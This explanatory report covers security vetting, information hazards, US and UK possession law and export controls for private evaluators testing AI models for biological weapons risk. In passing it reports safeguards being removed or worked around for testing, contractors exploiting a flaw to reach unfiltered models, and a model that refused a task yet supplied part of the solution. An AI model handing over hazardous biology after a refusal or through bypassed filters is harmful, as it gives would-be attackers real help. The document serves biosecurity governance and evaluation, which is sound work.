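# Security vetting and information controls for private evaluators of biological AI risk

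## What private evaluators hold and why it needs protection

A biological evaluation tests whether an AI model could help someone make or use a biological weapon. Developers run these tests on their own models, and several also bring in outsiders before a release. Some of these outsiders are government institutes. Others are private evaluators, which are companies and nonprofits that test AI models they did not build.

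To test AI models for biological risk, an evaluator has to gather material that a weapon maker would also want. It writes hard questions about dangerous pathogens, keeps the answers, and records a model's replies after the developer has switched off the safety filters. A government laboratory doing the same work can use security clearances and classification rules to protect this material, while a private evaluator relies on general law, its contracts and its own internal practices.

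### Who does the testing

The field is small. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, who runs the nonprofit Fathom, estimated that it has a few dozen organisations worldwide. Many of the best known do not specialise in biology. The most visible one that does is SecureBio, an American nonprofit. Mueller and Donoughe (2026) reported in *SecureBio AI* that SecureBio's AI team tripled its headcount in 2025.

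The consulting firm Deloitte and the contractor Signature Science worked with SecureBio on long virology tasks for Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, according to *SecureBio*, a third party's online digest of Anthropic's published evaluations. Nemesys Insights, a private company, built the Bacterial Biothreat Benchmark (B3), a set of 1,010 prompts about bacterial weapons. *Biothreat Benchmark Generation Framework for Evaluating Frontier AI Models III* (Ackerman, Wilson and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of B3 on a real model. The policy research institute RAND has looked at whether an AI agent can pick up and use biological tools, according to the newsletter *Five Things* (2026).

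Governments also run tests, for example through the UK AI Security Institute, but they hire private organisations as well. SecureBio belongs to a consortium, with Nemesys Insights and others, that won a three-year European Commission contract to monitor how AI might widen access to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. A private organisation can therefore hold test material for developers and a regulator at the same time.

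### How an evaluation runs

Evaluators start from a threat model, a description of who might attack, with what skills and with what weapon. Anthropic uses two. In CB-1, which the digest page *CB Threat Models* describes, people with something like an undergraduate science degree use an AI model to produce a known chemical or biological weapon. In CB-2, a well-resourced team uses the AI model in place of very rare experts to design a new weapon. The Nemesys team used a more detailed threat model, which divides a bacterial attack into categories, elements, tasks and finally single queries. Some of these fall outside biology, because an attacker also has to organise an operation and avoid notice.

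The evaluator then writes questions and tasks to match. Most evaluations are question sets. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded questions made up around 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. SecureBio's Virology Capabilities Test has 322 questions, mainly about what to do when a laboratory experiment goes wrong. Its World Class Bio set has 96 open questions, and a grader marks each answer against a list of things it must and must not contain. In an agentic task, the model gets software tools and has to carry a job through several steps. The job is often a proxy task, which is a harmless job chosen because success at it suggests ability at a dangerous one. In an uplift study, some people attempt a task with the model and others without it, and the evaluator compares the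 two groups.

Private evaluators also get access to models with safeguards removed. From 2 to 9 April 2026, SecureBio tested two checkpoints (saved versions) of OpenAI's GPT-5.5, for which OpenAI had turned off the filter that normally blocks hazardous biological requests. SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* describes work on a "railfree" variant of a later model, which lacked both the filter and the trained habit of refusing. Evaluators ask for such versions because testing only the guarded model would not show what a user could get by defeating the safeguards. The time allowed is short. NPR reported that SecureBio agreed to five business days for testing OpenAI's Astra and received four. The voluntary standard SecureBio follows says that an independent evaluation often needs at least twenty.

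Scoring can be automatic or by hand. SecureBio ran its question sets at least ten times on each model and compared the averages with the scores of human specialists. Three of its biologists also spent about 22 hours in open conversation with the GPT-5.5 checkpoints. B3 uses only human scoring. Its 15 experts each read between 200 and 400 of the 942 prompts with their answers, and rated every answer for accuracy, completeness, novelty, how readily a user would accept it, and how hazardous it would be in public.

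In the last step, SecureBio shows a draft report to the developer, which may point out confidential business information, and then publishes its own version. By then, SecureBio has accumulated a good deal of information that it will never publish.

### Five kinds of material

The philosopher Nick Bostrom introduced the term "information hazard" for true information whose spread could cause harm or enable someone to cause it. Truth matters here because a wrong answer about growing a pathogen would mostly waste a weapon maker's time.

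Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) gives some indication of who might seek the information evaluators hold. It lists suspected state-sponsored groups, financially motivated criminals and politically motivated individuals among the people who misused Anthropic's models. A state service could plausibly break into a small nonprofit's computers, while an amateur is more likely to depend on what somebody publishes or shares by mistake.

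The tests use pathogen sequences and functional data as inputs. A sequence is the order of letters in a genome, and functional data record what a gene or mutation does. In one of SecureBio's agentic tasks, a model has to plan pieces of viral DNA, which requires a target sequence. Many sequences are already in public databases, so a thief might gain little from a plain sequence file. A curated file that links sequences to measured effects is more useful, chiefly to a trained virologist, a state programme or someone training a specialised biological model. These data are most likely to leak through careless copying. For instance, when a tester pastes a sequence into a prompt, a copy goes to the developer's servers.

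Test questions and answers are dangerous in a different way, because a set of hard practical questions with correct solutions amounts to a troubleshooting guide. It would most help someone with some training who has got stuck. SecureBio's Human Pathogen Capabilities Test covers viruses that a panel of experts considered especially worrying. Ackerman and colleagues supply B3 without model answers, and they argue that this lowers the hazard of naming real high-risk bacteria in the prompts. Developers could also misuse a test by training a model on it, which would inflate the model's score. In a typical leak, a collaborator shares a file, the file reaches the web, and a later model learns from it. Some of Anthropic's evaluations ended up in training data, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

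Model outputs are the hardest to plan for, because the evaluator does not know what it will hold until the model has answered. Without the filters, GPT-5.6 Sol occasionally gave SecureBio potentially hazardous material, including analysis of which viral mutations carry pandemic potential. Refusals may be hazardous too, because SecureBio found that GPT-5.5 sometimes declined a task and then supplied part of the solution. Scoring adds to the danger, because a raw transcript mixes right and wrong answers, and an expert's marks show a reader which ones to trust. Scoring also creates more copies. The B3 experts worked online at their own convenience, and the team merged their ratings into one spreadsheet, so an insider or a poorly protected laptop could expose a large batch. Outputs can also be exposed through publication that evaluators do not control. The forum post *How to solve AI biosecurity*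 quotes a newspaper investigation that drew on transcripts from publicly available models.

Even a very short finding about a weakness, such as the name of a model that rarely refuses, can be useful to an attacker. Ackerman and colleagues withheld the name of the model they tested for this reason. It had declined only about 8% of prompts after the team deliberately worked around its safeguards. Withholding the name was especially sensible because the model was open-source, so anyone could obtain it and no developer could recall the copies. When a model stays on the developer's servers, a finding loses much of its value to an attacker once the developer has fixed the fault. SecureBio published that GPT-5.6 Sol refused 66% of high-risk prompts in one test, where the best models refuse over 90%. A figure like that could steer an attacker towards a model without revealing what to ask. Some findings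 also concern other people's defences, such as the checks that DNA manufacturers run on their orders, which the evaluator cannot repair itself.

Finally, evaluators have access to unreleased or unsafeguarded models through a login or an API key, a string of characters that lets a program use a model remotely. Someone who steals this access can ask the model their own questions, which makes it more useful than any stolen transcript. It would help novices as well as experts.

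The best evidence of how controls on such access fail comes from contractors rather than evaluators. According to The Next Web's account of Anthropic's risk report, roughly 50,000 people who rated or tested Claude through outside vendors between May 2025 and April 2026 could use it without the biological filters, and the same setting turned off logging of what the filters would have caught. Many vendors had no screening that could stop even a CB-1 attacker, and Anthropic conceded that such a person could probably have got a job as a tester. In a separate incident, a few contractors exploited a flaw to obtain an API key and used models outside their assigned work. For about two weeks, these included Mythos Preview, one of Anthropic's most capable models, also without the biological filters.

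Anthropic later used another model to search the 133 million exchanges from the unfiltered period, and it flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Most came from Anthropic's own staff or from deliberate safety testing. Employees read the other 62 and found no clearly concerning misuse. That result is reassuring, but the vendors' vetting would not have prevented a worse one. An evaluator with a handful of specialists is a much smaller target than a workforce of 50,000, but it requests the same unfiltered access, and its staff know far better what to ask the model.

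### Illegal, dangerous or merely confidential

Little of this is illegal to hold. US law mainly restricts possession of physical things, above all select agents, the listed pathogens and toxins that a laboratory may keep only after registering with the government. An evaluator that works entirely on computers can usually stay outside these restrictions.

Most of what a private evaluator holds is dangerous but legal. In the United States, it is generally lawful to own an answer key about a high-risk virus, or a transcript in which a model gives sound advice on making the virus more dangerous, although export and secrecy rules may limit whom the owner can show it to. Protection therefore has to come from something other than a ban on possession.

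A third category of information is confidential only for commercial reasons. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) gives information about computing power and training as examples. A leak would help competitors but would not help anyone make a weapon. A developer can choose to release its own trade secrets at any time, but its consent does not make a hazardous answer safe to publish.

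In practice, hazardous information and trade secrets get mixed up, and developers have a reason to let that happen. According to the Reuters reporting in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*, Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish because they were concerned about trade secrets, and the same information can bear on how risky a model is. SecureBio tries to keep the two reasons for withholding information separate. It withholds hazardous material on its own judgement and after consulting academics, civil society and governments. It also redacts a developer's protected intellectual property, but does not let developers remove results because they are unflattering. Access to an unreleased model without safeguards belongs in both categories because it is a company secret and a danger to the public.

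### Why the question became pressing in 2025 and 2026

A leaked transcript hardly mattered while models knew less biology than a good textbook, but that changed in 2025. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, it switched on stronger protections as a precaution because it could no longer confidently rule out that its best models would help people with basic scientific training develop biological weapons. By 2026, according to *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, it was treating several Claude models as able to give that help. Outside tests gave similar results. GPT-5.5 scored 52% on the Virology Capabilities Test, higher than every human specialist who had taken it, though specialists often answer only part of the test.

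These scores measure knowledge, but a weapon also requires materials and laboratory work. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* acknowledges this and expects danger to appear along a spectrum rather than at a clear threshold. Even without a clear threshold, test material is worth protecting if a model's answers already save a capable person time and someone is trying to use them. There is some evidence of such attempts. WDBO, reporting on Anthropic's September 2026 findings, described unnamed actors who had tried to use Anthropic's models for research that could have led to biological weapons.

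That September the developers also promised evaluators much greater access. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, committed his company to embedding outside evaluators, and on 12 September Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to do the same. Embedded evaluators work inside the company with access comparable to an employee's, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). On 18 September more than 100 signatories of AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) asked that evaluators keep full editorial control and take no payment that depends on their findings. At the end of the month six technology companies signed a voluntary White House accord that included a pledge to work with an independent external auditor or evaluator.

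The arrangements that followed were narrower, particularly for biology. In October Anthropic gave company hardware, office space and access to internal systems to six employees of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. NDTV reported that SecureBio got the lowest of three tiers, in which it reviews the chemical and biological chapter of Anthropic's August risk report and needs approval to publish. On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce to examine alignment, safeguards and monitoring. None of the four specialises in biology. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* lists source code, model checkpoints and training data among the things OpenAI may show them.

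Critics thought this fell well short of the pledge. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale complained in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for such work exist yet and that it expects to deepen the relationships. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the choice of assessors in late November but read the scheme as a retreat from employee-level access. If developers eventually give biological evaluators that access, the evaluators will hold far more than test questions and transcripts, and a leak from one of them could also expose a developer's internal systems.

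## What the law allows a private tester to possess

Because US law mainly restricts physical material, a nonprofit can keep the complete genome of the Ebola virus on a laptop without permission. In Britain, possessing such a file can be an offence. Some American and British researchers have proposed access controls for the most dangerous biological data, which would close part of the gap in the United States.

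### Select agents are physical things

The US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lists the pathogens and toxins that it considers a severe threat to public health. The current list, *HHS select agents and toxins* in the government's continuously updated online code of regulations (eCFR), has 36 entries, including Ebola virus, the plague bacterium, ricin and both smallpox viruses. The next eCFR section adds eight entries for "overlap" agents, which affect both people and animals, such as anthrax and Nipah virus. The Department of Agriculture keeps further lists under a 2002 statute on agricultural bioterrorism.

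The lists name particular organisms, so a dangerous pathogen can be missing from them. The HHS list does not include SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes COVID-19, but it does include versions of that virus that have been deliberately given virulence factors from the older SARS virus.

The rules also cover some DNA and RNA. Any nucleic acid that can produce an infectious form of a listed virus counts as a select agent. A synthetic or recombinant nucleic acid that encodes the toxic form of a listed toxin also counts if a cell or a cell-free system could make the toxin from it. A sequence stored as a file cannot produce a virus or a toxin, and the rules do not mention such files. HHS last amended the section in December 2024, and the wording was unchanged in August 2026. The definitions on eCFR also suggest that the rules do not cover files. They include a procedure for making regulated nucleic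 acids non-infectious, which a laboratory must support with test data and could not carry out on a file. Extending the rules to files would achieve little for the many sequences that are already public.

HHS excludes some physical material from its rules, including non-viable agents, weakened strains it has approved, and small amounts of certain toxins, such as up to 1 milligram of botulinum neurotoxin per principal investigator. The toxin allowance is set by weight and does not mention the DNA that encodes the toxin. An evaluator that uses a toxin gene in a laboratory test could therefore need to register even if it never makes the toxin.

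The federal criminal code, in govinfo's official text of *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, sets a maximum of five years in prison for anyone who knowingly possesses a select agent without the required registration, or who transfers one to a person they know, or have reasonable cause to believe, is unregistered. Certain people, including anyone under indictment for a serious crime, may not hold select agents at all, which is one reason the program runs background checks. The registration offence requires the holder to possess the agent knowingly, but its wording does not clearly require them to know that the agent is regulated. An evaluator that pays for laboratory work would therefore be unwise to rely on the people doing the experiments to check whether an agent is regulated.

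### Crimes that depend on purpose

Section 175 of the criminal code applies to any biological agent that meets the definition in section 178, not to a list of named agents. The definition covers any microorganism or infectious substance, or any natural, engineered or synthesised component of one, that can cause death, disease or certain other damage. Anyone who possesses such an agent for use as a weapon, or knowingly helps a foreign state or an organisation to do so, can go to prison for life. Anyone who knowingly possesses an agent of a type or in a quantity not reasonably justified by research, protection or another peaceful purpose can go to prison for up to ten years, even if they have no plan to attack anyone.

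For an evaluator that stores biological samples, the reason for holding each one is therefore part of its legal position. The government can also seize material without prosecuting anyone. According to govinfo, the Attorney General may seek a warrant to seize agents that have no apparent peaceful justification, and in an emergency officials can act without one. The owner can contest forfeiture on that ground by showing that the purpose is peaceful and that the type and quantity suit it. This would be much easier for an evaluator with a written protocol and a record of what it ordered.

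Congress passed the original law in 1990 to implement the Biological Weapons Convention, which bans such weapons, and added that it did not intend to restrict peaceful scientific research. A file is not a biological agent under the law's definition, so holding one does not break section 175. But an employee who sent a protocol to a group they knew was building a weapon would probably be assisting it, even if they never touched a pathogen.

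Section 842(p) deals with instruction more directly. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Bomb-Making Online* (2003), it punishes people who teach or distribute information about making or using explosives and weapons of mass destruction, a term that in federal law includes biological weapons. The offender must either intend that someone will use the information in a federal crime of violence or know that the recipient plans to, so the section is aimed at accomplices and does little about carelessness. Keeping an answer key in a locked folder is neither teaching nor distribution. Even publishing it in good faith would lack the required intent, and a vague worry that some reader might misuse it is not knowledge that a recipient plans to.

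### Smallpox

Section 175c makes it a crime to knowingly make, acquire or possess variola virus, the cause of smallpox, without the authority of the HHS Secretary, even for a good purpose. The minimum sentence is 25 years. Congress stated in its findings that no private person or company has a legitimate reason to hold the virus without explicit government authorisation.

The definition includes any virus that can cause human smallpox and any "derivative" of variola major with more than 85% of the gene sequence of variola major or variola minor. The percentage only helps to decide whether something is variola virus, so the definition does not cover a data file, even one that contains the whole sequence.

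The 85% threshold also worried scientists who work with related viruses. In 2006 a federal advisory board recommended that Congress repeal the section, because sequence similarity could not meaningfully define an agent and the wording might criminalise work on smallpox vaccine. HHS asked for a ruling, and the Justice Department's *Scope of the Definition of “Variola Virus”* (2008) concluded that a derivative must be made by people from variola major or its components. The section therefore does not cover cowpox or vaccinia, the virus in later smallpox vaccines, even if they exceed the threshold.

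That opinion reassured vaccine researchers, but it is less reassuring for people who test AI models. If a model redesigned the variola genome and a laboratory built the result, a prosecutor would have a good argument that the product is a derivative, because the opinion treats engineering and synthesis as human manipulation. The section also punishes attempts, so an evaluator that ordered DNA to check the design could face serious charges before any virus existed.

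### Britain's offence of possessing information

Section 58 of Britain's *Terrorism Act 2000* makes it an offence to collect, record or possess information of a kind likely to be useful to someone committing or preparing an act of terrorism. This includes electronic records, and a later amendment makes clear that collecting includes downloading. The offence as written does not require the holder to want to help a terrorist.

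A lot of an evaluator's material could fit this description. The clearest example is a set of correct answers to practical questions about growing a dangerous virus, and a transcript from a model without filters may be another. A plain genome file is more doubtful, since it is useful to many biologists and gives an attacker little practical help by itself.

A person charged under section 58 can defend themselves by showing a reasonable excuse. The current text's examples include journalism, academic research, and cases where the person did not know, and had no reason to believe, that a document contained such information. A university group would rely on the academic research example. A company that tests models for a fee may not be doing "academic research", but the examples are not exhaustive, so it could argue that safety testing is an equally good reason.

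In Britain, a private tester would probably have a strong case that its possession was excused if it could produce a contract, a protocol and a record of who needed which files. An employee who kept a copy after leaving would have a much weaker case, because the excuse depends on why that person had the document at the time. If an American evaluator shares a test set with a colleague in London, the colleague may need an excuse for having a file that is legal to own in Boston.

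### Breaking the law by accident

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an expert review of the evidence on AI risks, warns that researchers who study how AI assists weapons development, or publish what they find, may inadvertently violate national security laws or treaties such as the Biological Weapons Convention and the Chemical Weapons Convention. This risk applies especially to real-world uplift studies, so researchers often use proxy tasks, such as making pharmaceuticals or culturing low-risk bacteria.

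The warning is brief and does not identify a provision that an evaluator has broken, so the size of the risk is hard to judge. The treaties bind governments and affect private organisations mostly through national laws such as section 175. An American evaluator that writes questions and grades answers for a peaceful purpose does not seem close to breaking that section. In Britain the same work could fall under section 58, and secrecy and export rules can apply to information in either country.

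The warning applies better to laboratory studies. If an uplift study asked novices to make a real pathogen, a participant who unexpectedly succeeded could leave the organiser holding an unregistered select agent. The organiser would also have to justify the type and quantity of what the other participants made. Proxy tasks avoid most of these problems, but they give weaker evidence, because a person who can culture a harmless bacterium may still fail with a dangerous one.

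### A proposal to control the data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) proposes regulating some of the data directly. Its five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) sort data by how much training a model on it could add to a dangerous AI capability, such as predicting which variants of a pandemic virus would spread more easily. The name is modeled on laboratory biosafety levels, but the two scales do not correspond.

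| Level | What a model could learn from the data | Access | Main security measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| BDL-0 | Anything not listed below, which is the vast majority of biological data | Open | Optional monitoring |
| BDL-1 | General patterns in the genomes and proteins of viruses that infect eukaryotes (animals, plants, fungi and similar organisms) | Managed access | Audit logs, download limits, detection of unusual behaviour |
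| BDL-2 | How viruses from families likely to cause animal pandemics jump between species, survive in the environment or evade detection | Accredited identity | Hardware keys, hidden watermarks |
| BDL-3 | Transmissibility, virulence, immune evasion and resistance to treatment in viruses from families likely to infect humans | Approval of the use | Secure research environment, decoy data, behavioural biometrics |
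| BDL-4 | Changes that make viruses from potential pandemic families more transmissible, more virulent or better at evading immunity than known natural forms | Screening in advance | Facial recognition, records of where data came from, monitoring across institutions |

Each level includes the security measures of the levels below it. The top two levels use a secure research environment, a computing facility where approved users run their code where the data is held and can take away only results that have passed a check. Health researchers in England already work this way through a system called OpenSAFELY.

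All the restricted levels concern viruses, so data on anthrax or plague would apparently fall into BDL-0, although the bacteria that cause them are select agents. None of Bloomfield and colleagues' examples resembles a list of test questions or a transcript, so much of what a private evaluator holds would remain unregulated.

The case for the levels rests on models trained with and without viral data. ESM3, a model that generates proteins, performed noticeably worse on virus benchmarks when its developers left viral proteins out of the training data. The team behind Evo 2, a model of genomes, excluded viruses that infect eukaryotes, and the model did poorly at predicting the fitness of viruses that infect humans. Some of Bloomfield's co-authors later fine-tuned Evo 2 on sequences from human viruses, and it got better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen and which SARS-CoV-2 variants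 would escape immunity.

This is decent early evidence that sequences matter, which supports BDL-1. It provides less support for the stricter levels, which assume that functional data matter most. Pannu, Bloomfield and colleagues (2025) give that assumption some support in *Dual-use capabilities of concern of biological AI models*, where they describe a shortage of functional data as a current barrier to more capable models. But Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that several models predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and that they would have to revise the framework if models can generalise well enough without functional data.

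The proposed rules would cover only newly created data, so they would not stop anyone with Evo 2 from attempting a similar fine-tuning experiment on human virus sequences that are already public.

Some developers already leave out virology data voluntarily, though this has a drawback. The National Academies' report *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) notes that the most competitive AI systems build on models trained on enormous volumes of general data. Jassi Pannu, one of the framework's authors, told Axios that ordinary versions of ChatGPT and Claude are not the concern (*AI's big biosecurity blind spot*, 2026). Axios described specialised models that learn from DNA instead of text. An evaluator that tests only chatbots might therefore seldom need the restricted data.

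### How an evaluator would get access

Bloomfield and colleagues propose no separate route for evaluators, so an evaluator would presumably apply like any other researcher. For BDL-2 data, it would have to establish the identity of its staff; for BDL-3, obtain approval for the particular use; and for BDL-4, pass screening in advance. To enter a secure research environment, it would sign an agreement that ties the work to a public-interest project and forbids malicious or "unduly dangerous" aims.

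Safety testing should qualify as a public-interest project. But a proposal to test whether a model can make a virus more transmissible looks rather like the misuse the agreement forbids, so reviewers would need enough expertise to tell the difference.

The technical rules may be a bigger obstacle. Testing a developer's closed model on restricted data usually means sending the data to the developer's servers, which the secure environment is designed to prevent. The evaluator could instead bring an open model inside, train it there and report the results. But if the training data were highly hazardous, the proposal would bar the evaluator from taking out the weights (the numbers that make up the trained model).

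An evaluator of specialised models may also face restrictions on the models themselves. *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), an essay by a University of Virginia academic, describes a separate proposal from NTI|bio, the biosecurity programme of the Nuclear Threat Initiative. The proposal sorts biological AI tools into four risk levels, with requirements for users ranging from no identification to full project documents and institutional oversight. The academic doubts that university laboratories will adopt it, because promotion committees reward open code but not managed access.

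### Outbreaks and appeals

In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), the same academic raises a practical objection to the data levels. Scientists shared the first SARS-CoV-2 genome openly on 10 January 2020. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were studying how the virus binds to human cells, and Moderna and BioNTech were using the data to choose vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of that functional work might have fallen under BDL-3 or BDL-4. Even a short delay in sharing it could have slowed vaccines, diagnostic tests and forecasts.

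Bloomfield and colleagues anticipated the problem and would lift the restrictions on data about any pathogen that is causing a significant and ongoing outbreak. A companion article in *Science* suggests that expert panels could grant such exceptions. But in January 2020 nobody knew how significant the outbreak would become, and a panel would have had to decide with little evidence, possibly before its first meeting. The University of Virginia academic, who otherwise admires the proposal, wants a fast exception that does not wait for a committee. That seems right, but a very loose trigger would lift the restrictions on a new virus whenever someone reported an unusual cluster of cases, so the trigger would need to be defined carefully.

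The proposal has better safeguards for ordinary disputes. Congress would create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write the classification rules, which would bind private companies as well as scientists with government grants. Researchers would classify their own data before collecting it, a committee would review the decision by a guaranteed deadline, and researchers who lost could appeal to an independent body. Bloomfield and colleagues included these provisions because the committees that control genetic data at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to answer a request, and their refusals are difficult or impossible to appeal. An appeal would do little for a vaccine developer in the first weeks of an outbreak, but it could help an evaluator whose test a committee had mistaken for weapons work.

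### Four items held by one evaluator

Suppose an American evaluator has a public genome file for a listed virus, an unpublished table linking mutations in a human virus to transmissibility, a tube of synthetic DNA, and a viral sequence that a model designed during a test.

The genome file is the easiest case. The select agent rules and sections 175 and 175c do not apply to it, even if the virus is smallpox. The proposed data levels would not restrict it because it already exists. In Britain, the evaluator might have to consider section 58 but could point out that any biologist can download the same file.

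The table could do much more harm if it leaked, yet US law has no general ban on possessing it. Section 842(p) would apply only if someone passed it on with criminal intent or knowledge, although export rules may restrict whom the evaluator can share it with. Under the proposed levels, a new table of this kind would be BDL-3, or BDL-4 if it identified variants that spread better than the known natural forms of a virus from a family with pandemic potential. Section 58 is a more serious concern here than with the genome, because an attacker may learn from the table which changes to make.

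The rules for the tube depend on what the DNA can do. The evaluator needs a registration if the DNA can produce an infectious form of a listed virus, or if it encodes a listed toxin in a form that a cell could use. A short, harmless piece of a listed virus's genome would normally meet neither test. Section 175 could still apply to a fragment from an unlisted organism if the fragment can cause disease, and the evaluator would then need a peaceful reason for having that much of it. The Congressional Research Service notes that the same chapter of the code defines a "vector" to include a synthesised molecule that can carry a biological agent or toxin to a host, so the evaluator should also ask what the DNA could deliver. The data levels apply only to data about the tube's contents, not to the tube itself.

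The model-designed sequence is legal to possess in the United States, whatever it encodes. It is unclear where it would fall under the proposed levels. BDL-1 includes computer-predicted protein structures, so data need not come from a laboratory to count. But the BDL-4 examples include annotated sequences with demonstrated effects, and nobody has shown that this design works. The evaluator could find out by having the DNA made. The select agent rules might then apply if the design were a modified version of a listed virus, and section 175c if it were close enough to smallpox. A wholly new virus might not be on any list, which would leave section 175 and the question of whether testing an AI model was a good enough reason to build it.

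## How export controls reach evaluations and evaluators

US export controls cover knowledge as well as goods. An evaluator in the United States may keep an unpublished table of virus mutations without a permit, but showing it to a British colleague in the same office may legally count as an export to Britain. The Commerce Department's Export Administration Regulations (EAR) apply to goods, software and know-how with both civilian and military uses. The State Department's International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) apply to military items and their technical data.

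To tell whether either set of rules restricts a file, an evaluator must establish what the information is about, whether it already counts as public, who will receive it and whether that person needs a licence.

### What the information is about

The EAR start from a list of controlled items. According to the forum post *Using Export Controls to Reduce Biorisk*, entries 1C351, 1C353 and 1E001 together cover dangerous pathogens, their genetic material, and the technology for developing or producing them. "Technology" here means information. *How U.S. Export Controls Risk Undermining Biosecurity* (Bloomfield, Khawam and Schnabel, 2025) explains that it includes what someone needs to develop, produce or use a controlled item, such as proprietary methods for producing Nipah virus, the 1918 pandemic influenza virus or ricin.

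A document can discuss a listed virus without containing controlled technology. For example, a question about which family Nipah belongs to doesn't help anyone produce the virus, but an expert's correction to a failed production method might. Many of the troubleshooting questions in a hazardous test set probably fall between these two examples, and someone has to judge each one individually.

The ITAR cover a narrower group of agents, those specifically designed or modified for military purposes, in Category XIV of the US Munitions List. Information required to design, develop, produce or operate such an agent is "technical data". Most virology does not involve such information, but biological evaluations often cover the steps of an attack up to and including the weapon. Bloomfield and colleagues warn that even an informal conversation with a foreign national about how a model could help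 weaponise anthrax might be an export under the ITAR.

Proxy tasks should usually fall outside both regimes, because a method for growing a harmless bacterium is not a method for producing a listed one. This is less clear if the evaluator adds notes on how the result would apply to the dangerous relative.

### Why confidential results fall outside the exclusions

Both regimes exclude public information. Under the EAR, information counts as "published" once it is available to the public with no restrictions on sharing it further. Berkeley Lab's *Export Control Regulatory Agencies*, a guide for staff at a US national laboratory, gives libraries, open conferences, public websites and manuscripts submitted for publication as examples. The ITAR exclude information in the "public domain", meaning information available to the public through specific channels such as bookshops, libraries, patents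 and open conferences in the United States. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* points out that information excluded under the EAR may therefore still be controlled under the ITAR.

Export controls also exclude fundamental research, meaning research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely, but private evaluators will often struggle to use this exclusion. According to Berkeley Lab's summary, the ITAR exclusion applies to accredited American institutions of higher learning, so it does not cover companies or independent nonprofits. The EAR exclusion has no such limit, but researchers lose it if they accept restrictions for proprietary or national security reasons. Berkeley Lab warns its staff that research becomes subject to export controls if they sign a non-disclosure agreement about it or let a sponsor decide which results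 they may publish.

Evaluators routinely accept terms like these, as SecureBio did when it reviewed Anthropic's risk report. A developer's right to redact trade secrets restricts an evaluator less than a veto over results would, so a lot would depend on the contract.

Withholding an answer key because the answers are dangerous has the same effect, since the key is not published and the evaluator cannot claim that it intends to publish it. The EAR can therefore restrict a colleague from sharing the key privately with one trusted foreign specialist, even though the exclusion for published information would cover the same key on an open website. This is an odd result for a rule meant to stop proliferation, but the exclusion has a sensible purpose, since controlling information that anyone can find would achieve little.

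A model trained entirely on public text can still combine scattered facts into guidance that appears in none of its sources, or extend them into something new. Just Security argues that such an answer may never have been published in the legal sense. Releasing the model to the public does not publish the answer, because the model wrote it for one user. An evaluator testing an unreleased model under a confidentiality agreement has an even weaker case for treating its outputs as published.

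Just Security accepts that many outputs repeat public information and so qualify for the exclusions from export controls. But a specialist may need hours to identify those outputs, because the technical details must be compared with the regulations and with what others have already published. Fully classifying everything a model writes under the law could easily take longer than the test itself.

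A public benchmark is easier to handle than a private test set, because its makers can do the legal work once, before release, while a private set needs a new decision each time it goes to a new foreign recipient. WMDP, a set of questions about hazardous knowledge, went through legal review in 2024, and its makers also removed sensitive questions. Anyone who uses the released version can treat the questions as published. European export rules can also apply to research. The Dutch government, for example, required an export licence for a paper on H5N1 bird flu.

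### Who receives it

Controlled information can pass freely between US persons inside the country. US persons include citizens, permanent residents of any nationality, and certain protected individuals such as refugees. When someone in the United States releases controlled information to a person outside this group, even through an oral briefing or a demonstration, the law treats the release as a "deemed export". Under the EAR, the destination is the recipient's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residence.

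The need for a licence depends heavily on the regime. The EAR allow people to send certain biological technologies without a licence to members of the Australia Group, a 43-member body, mostly Western allies, that works against the spread of chemical and biological weapons. For recipients of other nationalities, the evaluator usually has to apply to the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the part of the Commerce Department that runs the EAR. One exception, License Exception GOV, covers foreign government agencies that work with the United States or an ally on biodefence or counterproliferation, but only for official use. It might help a government institute in London but would do little for a private evaluator there.

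Under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR), the State Department must authorise nearly every export of technical data to a foreign person. The exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia do not cover controlled information about biological agents. The department generally refuses applications to export to countries under a US arms embargo.

Suppose an evaluator in Boston has a team of four: a US citizen, a US permanent resident, a British national and a South African national. The British and South African nationals are on temporary visas, and South Africa is not a member of the Australia Group. During a test, an unreleased model produces a new and workable method for growing Nipah virus. In another session, it produces a method for turning anthrax into a military agent. Neither method is public, and a lawyer has concluded that the EAR control the first and the ITAR control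 the second.

| Team member | Nipah method (EAR) | Anthrax method (ITAR) |
|---|---|---|
| US citizen | May see it | May see it |
| US permanent resident | May see it | May see it |
| British national | Normally needs no licence, because Britain is in the Australia Group | Needs State Department authorisation |
| South African national | Needs a Commerce licence unless an exception applies | Needs State Department authorisation |

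The South African colleague cannot be present if the team leader reads out the Nipah method in a meeting, and neither the South African nor the British colleague can be present for the anthrax method. Having the British colleague join by video from London would make little difference, because sending the information there is an ordinary export to the United Kingdom.

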